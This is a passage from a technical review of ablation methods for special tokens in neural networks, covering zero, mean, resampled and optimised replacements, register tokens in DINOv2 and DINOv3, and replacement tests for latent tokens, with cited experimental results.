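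Mylonas and colleagues decided against using BERT's mask token. BERT learned to predict masked words from their context, so it might reconstruct the word that the experimenter wanted to remove. A model trained this way could similarly work out the task from the rest of the input when its task identifier is masked, and so appear not to need the identifier.

Both tokens have trained vectors only in models that were trained with them. Many current language models split rare words into smaller pieces and so have no use for an unknown token, and most models that generate text were not trained to fill in blanks. Adding either token to such a model creates a new, untrained vector, which has the same problem as visible padding. Even in BERT, the unknown token normally stands for a word of the text, so it would be unusual in a slot that always held an identifier.

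### A null token from label dropout

Developers can avoid unfamiliar fillers by training the model to handle a missing identifier. In a technique called label dropout, they replace the identifier with a special *null token* in a random share of the training examples. Suppose a model has six tasks, a million training examples spread evenly over them, and a dropout rate of 10%. The null token then appears 100,000 times and each identifier 150,000 times, so the null token is almost as familiar to the model as a real identifier.

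The best-known use is *classifier-free guidance* in image generators. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps, and a label or description *c* specifies what the picture should show. At each step the model predicts the noise in the current image *x* twice, once with the label and once with the null token ∅, and combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = ε(*x*, ∅) + *w* × [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*, ∅)]

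With *w* = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the label. Larger values exaggerate the label's contribution, so the picture matches the label more closely. The part in square brackets is the model's output with the label minus its output without it. This difference is an ablation effect measured within one model, on the kinds of input it was trained on.

A null token can also preserve what the slot does besides identifying the task. *Reducing Representational Interference in Retrieval Embeddings with Trainable Prefix Tokens* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) put four trainable tokens in front of every text while training six embedding models. The tokens were the same for every input, so they carried no information about it, but average search scores rose in all six models, in one case from 0.438 to 0.478. In the model examined more closely, common words such as "the" shifted some of their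 attention from the token that summarises the text to the new tokens. Replacing an identifier with a trained null token may keep this benefit and remove only the task information, whereas deletion removes both.

The main drawback is that the null token teaches the model to guess. If the dropout is random and the model learns its training data perfectly, its output *y* for input *x* follows

P(*y* | *x*, ∅) = Σ*c* P(*c* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

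where *c* runs over the tasks. The model weighs each task by how likely it is for that input. Suppose half the English sentences in a translation dataset have Dutch translations, 30% Italian and 20% Romanian. Given an English sentence and the null token, the model will usually write Dutch. A test on Dutch would then show little dependence on the identifier, while a test on Romanian would show a great deal.

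The null token must also be in place before training, because adding it later requires fine-tuning, which produces a different model from the one under study. For example, the *Omnilingual ASR* speech recogniser depended far less on its language code when half its training samples had lacked the code. A model trained with label dropout therefore gives a good estimate of what the task information adds, but doesn't reliably show how badly a model trained without dropout would fail.

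Developers have to drop the identifier equally often in every task. Otherwise its absence becomes a clue to the task, as it may have in MiniGPT-v2.

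## Zero, mean and best-constant embeddings: what stays in the slot

Embedding ablation works even on models trained without a null token, as most are, because the vector written into the slot doesn't have to be a token's embedding. An experimenter can use zeros, a mean embedding or the embedding of a resampled identifier, or can search for the vector that harms performance least.

### A shared part and a task part

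Let *eₜ* be the embedding of the identifier for task *t* in a model with *K* tasks. Each embedding is the sum of two parts:

*eₜ* = *s* + *dₜ*

The shared part *s* is the average of all *K* embeddings, and the task part *dₜ* is what remains. Because *s* is the same for every task, it can't indicate which task to perform, but it may still help the model, for example by making the slot a usable attention sink.

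Suppose a model has two tasks with two-dimensional embeddings, *e*_A = (3, 1) and *e*_B = (−1, 1). Their mean is *s* = (1, 1), and their differences from the mean are *d*_A = (2, 0) and *d*_B = (−2, 0).

| Ablation | Slot on task A | Slot on task B | Shared part | Task part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | Kept | Kept |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over both tasks | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Kept | Removed |
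| Resample over both tasks | (3, 1) or (−1, 1) | (3, 1) or (−1, 1) | Kept | Drawn at random |
| Mean or resample within one task | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | Kept | Kept |

A model that only requires a plausible embedding in the slot should therefore do badly with zeros and well with the mean, while one that relies on the token to identify its task should do badly with both.

However, the mean may not be neutral. In this example, the mean (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with *e*_A and 0 with *e*_B, because *e*_A is longer and dominates the average. Most transformers normalise a vector's length before using it, so this mean would look much more like task A than task B. If both embeddings are scaled to the same length before averaging, the mean has a similarity of 0.53 with each.

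### Choosing the reference set

The last row of the table shows the one-task error described in the introduction. An unbalanced reference set causes a milder version of it. If 90% of the examples come from task A, the mean is (2.6, 1), which is close to *e*_A, so task A will seem to depend very little on its identifier. The mean should therefore weight every task equally, however many examples each has.

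With *K* equally common tasks, resampling the identifier returns the original with probability 1/*K*. With two tasks, half the examples keep their original identifier, so a measured drop of 20 points means a drop of 40 points on the examples whose identifier changed. Dividing the measured drop by 1 − 1/*K* corrects for this.

The changed examples are swaps like those in the OneFormer experiment. Resampling over all three identifiers would lower that model's panoptic quality on Cityscapes by about 17.3 points, the average of the drops for the panoptic (0), instance (41.6) and semantic (10.3) identifiers. This average doesn't represent any of the three cases well.

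At later layers, the effect of a one-task reference set depends on where the identifier is. If the identifier comes first in a text-generating model's input, it can attend only to itself. Its vector then depends only on the task at every layer, so a one-task mean still removes nothing. In MiniGPT-v2 the identifier comes after the image, so its later activations can also contain information about the image. A one-task mean could then lower performance by removing some of that image information, even though it keeps the task information.

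### The length of the mean

Averaging many identifiers usually produces a short vector. If all *K* embeddings have length *L*, the squared length of their mean is

‖*s*‖² = (1/*K*²) × (*K* *L*² + the dot products of all ordered pairs of different embeddings)

If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, their dot products are close to zero and ‖*s*‖² ≈ *L*²/*K*, so the mean has length of about *L*/√*K*. That is a quarter of an identifier's length for 16 tasks, and would be about a tenth for Whisper's 99 language tokens. The identifiers then have no real common component, and the "shared part" is only what is left over from averaging.

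Trained identifiers may well have something in common. If the average cosine similarity between different identifiers is *c*, the formula becomes

‖*s*‖² = *L*² × (1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) *c*)

With *K* = 16, the mean is 0.54 times as long as an identifier when *c* = 0.25, compared with 0.25 times when *c* = 0. Its relative length is therefore a quick check on how much the identifiers share.

Normalisation can keep a short mean from being a weak input. *RMS normalisation*, which many current models use, divides a vector by the square root of its average squared coordinate, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. This stretches the short mean to about the size of an ordinary identifier before the first attention layer uses it. For 16 orthogonal identifiers, the stretched vector has a similarity of 0.25 with each, so the model receives a faint mixture of all 16 tasks, which did not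 occur in training.

The original short vector also remains in the slot, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Because the first layer computes its output from the stretched version, the output is about four times as large relative to the slot's own vector as it normally would be. The experimenter can avoid this by scaling the mean to length *L* beforehand, although the vector would still be a mixture.

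### Zeros in the first slot

Some text-generating models, such as Llama, use rotary position encoding and RMS normalisation and have no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication). If the task identifier is the first token in such a model and the experimenter replaces its embedding with zeros, normalisation leaves the vector at zero.

1. RMS normalisation leaves the zeros unchanged. A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero.
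2. The slot's query, key and value vectors are matrix products of zeros, so they are zero too. Rotating them has no effect.
3. The first slot can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, which is zero.
4. The feed-forward network also returns zeros, because it has no biases and the usual activation functions map 0 to 0.
5. The next layer therefore starts with zeros, and the same steps repeat.

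Zeroing the embedding once thus has the same effect as zeroing the slot at every layer.

The slot still affects later tokens. A token's attention score for the slot is its query multiplied by a zero key, which is 0, and the softmax turns this into *e*⁰ = 1. If *Z* is the sum of the exponentiated scores for the other visible tokens, then in any one head

output with a zero slot = *Z*/(*Z* + 1) × output without the slot

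Gong (2026) derives the same factor in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*. Since renumbering has no effect in this design, zeroing the first slot is the same as deleting it and then shrinking the output of every attention head. The table shows the amount of shrinkage for the token x4, assuming x4 gives the same score to each of the words x1 to x4.

| Score for each word | *Z* | Weight on the zero slot | Size of the output compared with deletion |
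|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.3 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| −3 | 0.2 | 83.4% | 16.6% |

Normally only the differences between a token's attention scores matter, so training does little to keep their overall level in a particular range. Fixing one score at 0 makes that level matter. A head that gives every other token a low score puts most of its weight on the zero slot, much as it would with an attention sink. The effect is smaller in long texts. With 1,000 other tokens at a score of −3, the zero slot gets only 2% of the weight.

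According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Miller suggested in 2023 adding a constant to attention's softmax denominator, so that a head could give almost no weight to any token and would not need a sink. A zero slot adds such a constant to a model trained without one.

However, a zeroed slot is a poor substitute for a strong sink. If x4 scores the identifier at 5 and each of the four words at 0, the words together get 2.6% of its attention. Their share rises to 80% after zeroing and 100% after deletion, so their contribution grows about 30-fold and 38-fold, respectively. A model that collapses when it loses its first token would probably also collapse when that token is zeroed. A vector that stays zero can't become a strong sink, whereas ordinary words in first position can in Llama.

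### Biases, positions and earlier tokens

The derivation fails if anything in the model can turn zeros into non-zero values, as in GPT-2. Li and Janson explain that GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward networks include biases, and that its input is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. If the experimenter zeroes only the token embedding, the position vector stays in the slot. Zeroing the sum removes both, but the biases in the first layer then produce non-zero keys and values. A report of "zero ablation" in such a model should therefore specify which vector the experimenter set to zero.

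An earlier token has a similar effect even without biases. If the prompt starts with BOS and the identifier comes second, the zeroed identifier has a zero query, so it scores all visible tokens at 0 and gives them equal weight. In the first layer, its attention output is the average of BOS's value vector and its own zeros, which is half of BOS's value vector. Normalisation then scales up even a small result like this, so the slot soon contains a vector based on BOS. If the identifier comes after an image or a sentence, the slot fills with an average of that material instead. The slot still carries no direct task information.

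Gong measured how zero tokens affect ordinary attention in small transformers that make predictions from tables, with one token per column. Gong trained two-layer models with 32-dimensional vectors on five datasets, using three random seeds for each. Adding one zero token at test time changed the predictions by 0.0739 on average (root mean square), and adding four changed them by 0.218. With a modified attention mechanism that ignores zero vectors, the changes were 0.00004 and 0.00016.

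The larger changes reflect more than the added 1 in the denominator, because the inserted tokens didn't stay zero. The models let every token attend to all the others, and by the last layer the inserted tokens' largest coordinates were between 1.8 and 7.4. Gong measured the change in predictions rather than the loss of accuracy, and added the zeros as extra tokens instead of replacing a task identifier with them.

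A second experiment shows that the rest of a network can fill an empty slot. Gong combined the modified attention with ordinary position vectors, normalisation and feed-forward networks that included biases. The largest coordinate of an inserted token reached 7.98, the same as with ordinary attention. The slot stayed at zero only when Gong changed the other components too.

Training with zero tokens also makes them less disruptive. When Gong included up to four zero columns in training, the ordinary models' accuracy did not change on two datasets and fell by 0.1 percentage points on a third. On a fourth, with only 30 test examples, it rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. A model trained with an identifier in every input has had no training with zero tokens in that slot.

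### The constant that does the least damage

Zeros and means are only two of the infinitely many vectors that an experimenter could write into the slot. In *optimal ablation*, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

*a*ₒₚₜ = the *a* that minimises E[ *L*(M(*X*, *a*), M(*X*)) ]

Here M(*X*) is the intact model's output on input *X*, M(*X*, *a*) is its output when the component under study has the value *a*, and E is the average over a reference set. The loss *L* measures how much the two outputs differ. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. The resulting constant is like a null token that the experimenter fits after training.

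The method addresses spoofing, in which a replacement inserts misleading information. If two replacements both contain no information about the input and one does more harm, lost information can't explain the difference, so Li and Janson attribute all the excess damage to spoofing. They also prove that no random replacement independent of the input can do better on average than the best constant. The random replacement's expected loss is an average over the values it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term.

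The mean is the best constant in special cases, such as when the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is the squared difference. These conditions don't generally hold for a task slot, because attention and normalisation are nonlinear.

To compare the methods, Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They also tested *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

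| Ablation | Effect of the best constant as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, resampling nearly six times as much, and the mean three times as much. Most of the damage measured with the older methods therefore came from the replacement value. The best constant also gave the ranking of components closest to that from counterfactual ablation, which is some evidence that it measures something real and isn't just gentler.

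These were components inside the network, not tokens. Li and Janson tested something closer to a task identifier when they studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the embeddings of a sentence's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a fitted constant. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, and to 12.3% when they added random noise to the embeddings instead. The constant lowered the probability more because noise leaves some information about the subject. Li and Janson fitted the constant to find out which components could restore the answer, so one fitted only to preserve the answer might have lowered the probability less.

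### Fitting a constant to a task slot

For a task slot, the search has to cover all the tasks equally. With *eₜ* as the identifier for task *t*, the formula becomes

*a*ₒₚₜ = the *a* that minimises (1/*K*) Σ*ₜ* E*ₜ*[ *L*(M(*X*, *a*), M(*X*, *eₜ*)) ]

where E*ₜ* is the average over inputs for that task. If the experimenter fits the constant on task A alone, the best solution is *e*_A itself, which reproduces the original output exactly and has a loss of zero. Gradient descent would not even have to find it, because Li and Janson's procedure starts from the mean, and the mean over one task is already *e*_A. The ablation would show no dependence in any model, however much the model relied on its identifier. Fitting a separate constant for each task would produce the same false result.

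The two-task example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose the model performs task A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−4*x*)), where *x* is the first number in the slot, and task B otherwise. It almost always performs A with *e*_A, where *x* = 3, but does so 1.8% of the time with *e*_B, where *x* = −1. The table measures the loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

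| Replacement | *x* | Loss on task A | Loss on task B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.02 | 3.86 | 1.94 |
| Resample | 3 or −1 | 2.01 | 5.85 | 3.93 |
| Best constant | 0.009 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

With the mean in the slot, the model performs task A 98% of the time, so it does well on A and fails on B. Resampling is worst on average because half the examples get the wrong identifier, and the model then confidently performs the wrong task. The best constant makes both tasks about equally likely. Zero does just as well, but only because this model ignores the second number in the slot. If the model needed a 1 there to process the input normally, zeroing would also disrupt that processing, and the best constant would be (0.009, 1).

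A real model may not have such a neutral value. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no constant that works as a compromise between the possibilities. A task identifier is a clear example, since in training it always named exactly one task. Even the best constant may then carry some misleading information, and the drop would still be larger than the loss of task information alone would cause.

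An optimised constant can also cause the opposite error. Li and Janson warn that it may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. In a task slot, a fitted vector might lead the model to infer the task from the wording of the input, a cue it normally ignores. The drop would then be small even though the intact model relied on its identifier. The result shows what the model can do with the best uninformative vector in the slot, which isn't necessarily what it does in normal use.

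Li and Janson's loss compares the ablated model with the intact one rather than with the correct answers, so any change counts as damage. Removing Whisper's translation token improved its Russian output, but this loss would have counted the improvement as damage. For generated text, averaging the loss over all words can also hide the effect of the ablation if the evaluation supplies the correct earlier words, since these soon reveal the target language.

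### No fixed order of severity

In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), zeroing understated a model's dependence, although Li and Janson's results might suggest that it always exaggerates it. Oskin trained a twelve-layer language model with the GPT-2 small architecture and identified a *circuit* for each prediction, the small set of components that contribute most to that prediction. One test removed the circuit, and the other kept only the circuit and replaced everything else.

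| Replacement | Circuit removed: prediction changes | Only circuit kept: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

A third of the circuits appear able to produce the prediction alone when tested by zeroing, but almost none do when tested by resampling. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model computes at a given position lowers the predicted word's score. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this effect too, so the correct word can score higher than in the intact model. Mean and resampled values preserve some of the effect.

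When Oskin removed the circuit itself, the choice of replacement made little difference, because the prediction loses a large contribution whatever value takes the circuit's place. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They ablated the five attention heads, out of 1,024, that their method identified as most important for mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with means. On simple arithmetic it fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points. These differences between zeros and means are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the comparison may slightly favour zeroing because Bair and colleagues selected the heads by zeroing.

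Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their experiments on six tasks and five models with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions as with zero ablation.

The results for GPT-2 small are compatible with these. Li and Janson's figures describe the median component, which probably matters little for the task, so misleading information can easily account for most of the measured damage. Bair and colleagues chose heads whose removal does great harm, and for those heads the loss of useful computation probably outweighs the effect of the replacement.

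All four studies concern components inside the network, not input tokens. Zeroing an attention head removes one of many contributions to the vector at each position, whereas zeroing a token's embedding removes the slot's entire starting vector. Register tokens are closer to the embedding case, and replacing them with zeros did far more damage than replacing them with averages. If part of a task identifier's vector lowered the score of the correct answer, however, zeroing would remove that part along with the task information, and the model would seem to depend on its identifier less than it does.

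## Zeroing register tokens in DINO vision models, and three milder replacements

Parodi and colleagues replaced register tokens in trained image models with zeros and with three milder alternatives, keeping the models and token slots the same. This is the clearest direct test of whether zeroing a special token exaggerates a model's dependence on it. Registers don't identify a task, so the results apply to task identifiers only with some changes.

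### Registers and the [CLS] token

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a token. It also adds a [CLS] token, whose final vector summarises the whole image, and some models add further tokens called registers. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues proposed registers in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) after finding that large image models reused about 2% of their patch tokens, mostly in plain background areas, to store information about the whole image. These tokens' vectors were about ten times as long as normal and had lost much of the detail of their own patches. Training models with a few registers eliminated the oversized patch vectors.

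Each register starts as the same learned vector for every image and picks up information about the image from layer to layer. Standard classifiers and segmentation tools use only the [CLS] and patch vectors, so overwriting a register can affect their results only through other tokens' attention to it.

### Models, tasks and overwriting after every block

The main comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of Meta models trained on unlabelled images, each with four registers. Parodi and colleagues tested a small version (about 21 million parameters) and a base version (about 86 million) of each. All have 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network. *DINOv3* (2025) explains that the newer family has larger patches, a different position encoding and an extra training objective that preserves the similarities between patches. Differences between the families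 therefore can't be attributed to the registers alone.

The researchers kept the models' weights fixed and measured how useful the output vectors were for several tasks:

- *Classification*: a linear classifier assigns an image to one of 1,000 categories using its final [CLS] vector. They used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- *Segmentation*: a linear classifier labels each patch as one of 21 classes, scored by mean IoU.
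- *Patch matching*: for each patch in one altered view of a photograph, the program finds the most similar patch in another view. A match is correct if it lands within one patch of the right place.

They overwrote the registers repeatedly as the model processed an image:

1. The first block runs normally.
2. The program replaces the four register vectors in the block's output.
3. The next block reads the replacements and computes new register vectors, which pick up information about the image again.
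4. The program overwrites these too, and continues in this way through the last block.

If the program overwrote the registers only once, they could pick up image information from the patches again in later blocks. Overwriting them after every block prevents them from carrying that information from one block to the next.

The researchers replaced the register activations with zeros or with one of three milder options. For *mean replacement*, they used each layer's average register activations over 5,000 images. For *noise replacement*, they drew random values with the same mean and variance in each dimension. For *shuffling*, they randomly swapped registers between images in the same batch, with a new swap at every layer. An image could therefore receive one image's registers after block 3 and another's after block 4, which never happens in normal use.

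### Large drops only with zeros

The table gives the results for the small models, in percent.

| Registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 matching | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 matching | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
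| Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers in DINOv3 lowered classification by 36.6 points and segmentation by 30.9. The three milder replacements did almost no harm, although they also remove the information that the registers hold about the particular image. Losing that information therefore can't explain the drops, and a test with zeros alone would have made the registers seem indispensable.

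The base models showed the same pattern. In DINOv3, zeroing the registers lowered classification from 73.3% to 36.8% and segmentation from 83.4% to 59.6%, while the milder replacements changed neither by more than 0.1 points. In DINOv2, classification fell from 74.5% to 55.2% with zeros and stayed between 74.3% and 74.7% with the milder replacements. The largest drop from any mild replacement, across both sizes and all three tasks, was 0.8 points.

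An earlier experiment supports the result for mean replacement. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports replacing every register with its mean after every layer in four sizes of DINOv2. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest DINOv2 model. Parodi and colleagues overlooked this experiment when they wrote that register studies had used zeroing without such controls. However, they added a direct comparison with zeroing, two more replacements, DINOv3, and tasks that use patches.

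### Three supporting checks

Parodi and colleagues measured how far each replacement changed the rest of the network. They compared each final patch vector with the one from the unablated run, using cosine similarity. They also compared attention patterns using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two sets of attention weights *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, this is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

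where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if the weights are identical. The table shows both measures for the small models, with the divergence taken at the last layer.

| Registers | Patch similarity, DINOv2 | Patch similarity, DINOv3 | Attention divergence, DINOv2 | Attention divergence, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.605 | 0.584 | 0.144 | 0.177 |
| Mean | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
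| Noise | 0.955 | 0.998 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shuffled | 0.952 | 0.998 | Not reported | Not reported |

The divergence was zero in the first layer, where the input was still the same, and grew through the later layers under zeroing. This fits the explanation that zeros are off-distribution and that each block amplifies the disturbance.

As a third check, the researchers zeroed four random patch tokens instead of the four registers. Classification scores fell by only 1.0 point in the small DINOv2 and 0.5 in the small DINOv3, and by 2.3 points in the base DINOv3. Zeroing therefore does more harm in some token positions than in others.

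However, the random patches are a poor match for the registers because they receive much less attention. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, [CLS] gave 29.1% of its attention to the four registers. That left at most 70.9% for the 196 patches, so four random patches received at most about 1.4% on average. Zeroing the four patches with the most attention would have been a fairer comparison.

This check can also mislead. Zeroing the registers did great harm and zeroing random patches did little, so an experimenter with only those results would probably conclude that the registers hold vital information. Only the milder replacements showed that this conclusion was wrong. A random-token control for a task identifier can mislead in the same way.

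Two kinds of evidence wrongly suggested that registers in the small models were specialised. In each model, the register that disrupted attention most when zeroed was also the one from which a classifier could best predict the image's category. But the models performed just as well when their registers were replaced with those from other images.

### Replacing [CLS] as a positive control

The mild replacements might have preserved performance only because they are too weak to reveal any dependence, so Parodi and colleagues also replaced [CLS] with its mean. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros and equal to guessing among 1,000 categories. Mean replacement therefore does destroy performance when a task needs the content of the overwritten token.

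The control is less demanding than it looks, because the program also overwrites [CLS] after the last block, and the classifier reads that vector. The classifier therefore receives the same input for every image and predicts the same class, which is correct for one image in a thousand. The result confirms that the code overwrote the intended token, but registers, unlike [CLS], could affect the classifier only indirectly, through attention.

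A harder test would replace [CLS] with its mean and then score segmentation, which uses only the patches. For [CLS], Parodi and colleagues report segmentation scores only after zeroing. Zeroing it lowered the score by 37.1 points in the small DINOv2 without registers but by 0.7 points in the version with them. They conclude that registers protect the patches from depending on [CLS]. That may be right, but the 37.1-point drop could be partly spurious for the same reason as the drops from zeroing registers.

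Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) provide a better positive control in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*. They trained a decoder network to reconstruct images from the patch and register vectors of the base-size DINOv2, then changed only the registers while keeping the decoder and patches fixed. They compared the original and reconstructed images using DISTS, which measures differences in structure and texture, so lower scores mean a closer match.

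| Registers given to the decoder | DISTS |
|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.104 |
| Predicted from the image's patches | 0.112 |
| Mean over the training images | 0.129 |
| Predictions for other images | 0.133 |

Here the decoder reads the registers through attention, and both the mean and the shuffled predictions made its output clearly worse. Mild replacements can therefore detect when a model depends on a token's content through attention. The registers apparently helped with brightness and colour, since adding them to averaged patch vectors made an image's average colour easier to predict.

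Drexlin and colleagues changed the registers at the decoder's input, not inside DINOv2, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Parodi and colleagues. It does limit that finding to tasks that don't need the registers' content. Parodi and colleagues restrict their conclusion to frozen features and name image generation as an open question.

The decoder is another example of a model that relies on a token more than it benefits from training with it. On two other image collections, decoders trained without registers scored only 0.005 to 0.007 worse than those trained with them. Giving mean registers to a decoder trained with real ones made its score 0.025 worse.

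### How strong the mild replacements are

Parodi and colleagues argue that the mild replacements "genuinely perturb internal representations", so the unchanged scores are informative. This argument is reasonable for DINOv2, where a patch similarity of 0.952 means the vectors turned by about 18 degrees. In DINOv3, similarities of 0.998 and 0.999 mean the vectors turned by only three or four degrees, compared with 54 degrees under zeroing. The classifier and segmentation tool therefore received nearly the same input from DINOv3, so their scores could hardly change.

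This may be because the registers differ a lot between images but have little influence on the patches, or because they are nearly the same for every image, so shuffling hardly changes them. Patch similarity can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only the effect of the replacement. Telling them apart requires the distance between each register and its replacement, which is missing.

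Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, show that this distance needs careful measurement. In the largest DINOv2 model, the longest register vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. But a few very large coordinates dominated that figure, and the normalisation before attention shrinks them. The remaining coordinates can still carry information about the image. Similarity should therefore be measured after normalisation, on the vector that enters the attention layer.

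Like an identifier's embedding, a register's activation has a shared part *s*, here the average over images, and a part *d*(*x*) specific to image *x*. All three milder replacements keep *s*, and only zeroing removes it. The results therefore show that the tested tasks don't need *d*(*x*), but they don't show whether the model needs this particular *s* or would work with any plausible vector. Testing random vectors with the usual length but without the usual average would help distinguish these two possibilities.

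An experiment on another image model, OpenCLIP, suggests that a suitable constant is enough to maintain accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) switched off the few neurons that create the model's oversized tokens, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, each an average over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. The heads seem to require a fixed target for attention, like the sinks in language models.

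Registers nonetheless contain information about an image's category. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on a register of the large DINOv2 and reached 83.1% on ImageNet. The category is evidently available elsewhere too, since *Massive Activations* reports that fixing all of that model's registers to their means lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 points. In the larger DINOv2 models, Lappe and Giese found that the last attention layer takes most of what it adds to [CLS] from the registers. Overwriting the registers at every layer may therefore show that the model can work without their content, even if it normally uses it.

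*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that conflicts with the others, using the same small DINOv2 with registers. Replacing one register with a mean changed the model's representations very little, but replacing a second lowered their similarity to the originals to about 0.50. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four and measured 0.959. Varma and colleagues don't say what they averaged over, and an average over something other than images could be as implausible as zeros. Parodi and colleagues' result is more credible because it agrees with *Massive Activations*.

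Parodi and colleagues also don't say whether they trained a new classifier for each replacement or reused the one trained on intact features. If they trained new ones, those classifiers could have adapted to a consistent shift in the vectors. The unchanged scores would then show that the information survived, but not that an existing classifier would still work.

### Running the test on a task identifier

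For a task identifier, the overwriting has to start at the input embedding. Parodi and colleagues could let the first block run normally because every image enters it with the same registers. A task identifier already specifies the task when it enters the first block, so the other tokens could attend to it there before it is overwritten.

Any resample ablation of a task identifier has to swap tokens between examples from different tasks. Parodi and colleagues note a similar problem with registers, where the strength of their shuffle depends on which images are in the same batch. If all the images in a batch showed dogs, the shuffled registers could still indicate a dog.

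Shuffling within a task is still a useful control at later layers if the identifier can pick up information about the input by attending to it. Suppose a translation model scores 80 normally, 77 with the slot's activations taken from another sentence with the same target language, and 35 with activations from a sentence with a different target language. The first swap lowers the score by 3 points without changing the task, so about 42 of the 45 points lost in the second come from the wrong task information. As with any swap, part of that loss reflects the model following the wrong identifier.

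Noise replacement has one advantage over the mean. If it matches the mean *s* and the variance of the *K* identifier embeddings in each dimension, its expected squared length is

‖*s*‖² + total variance = average of ‖*eₜ*‖² over the tasks

so it is about as long as a real identifier, while the mean is usually shorter. It is still much less natural in a task slot than in a register. Registers vary from image to image, so noise can fall close to values the model has met, whereas a task slot has only ever held a few fixed vectors at the input.

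A large drop in score after noise or mean replacement is therefore ambiguous for a task identifier, though for a register it would be fairly good evidence that the model depends on the token's content. An unchanged score is easier to interpret, as long as the test includes a positive control, such as translation from English into several languages. If shuffling identifiers across languages doesn't lower the score in that control, the experimenter has probably overwritten the wrong slot or left the language information somewhere else.

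## Checking the result: blocked attention and planted hidden pathways

If later layers make up for the overwritten vector, the score can stay the same even though the model normally relies on the token. This problem came up in research on *latent tokens*, extra tokens that some image-and-text models process before answering. Developers hope these tokens will hold intermediate visual information. Latent tokens don't identify a task, but experimenters test them in much the same way.

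### The Token Replacement Test

*Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) proposes the Token Replacement Test as a standard procedure. The test keeps the prompt, image and number of tokens fixed, and changes only the vectors in the latent slots just before the language model processes them. The replacements are zeros, plain random noise, noise with the mean and spread of the usual latent vectors, or copies of the first latent vector in every slot. The experimenter can also insert the correct values where they are known.

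If zeros and noise lower the score and correct values raise it, the model uses the tokens' content. If the score doesn't change, their benefit probably comes from the extra slots or from side effects of training. The table shows accuracy in percent for three published systems and for a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to describe depth with 100 code tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

| Replacement | CoVT | Mirage | Mull-Tokens | Depth codes |
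|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 76.3 | 63.7 | 71.2 |
| Zeros (for codes, one constant code) | 59.0 | 51.5 | 63.4 | 58.9 |
| Plain noise (for codes, random codes) | 21.4 | 74.8 | 63.9 | 51.3 |
| Matched noise | 74.7 | 76.3 | 63.3 | – |
| First vector repeated | 76.3 | 75.8 | 63.7 | – |

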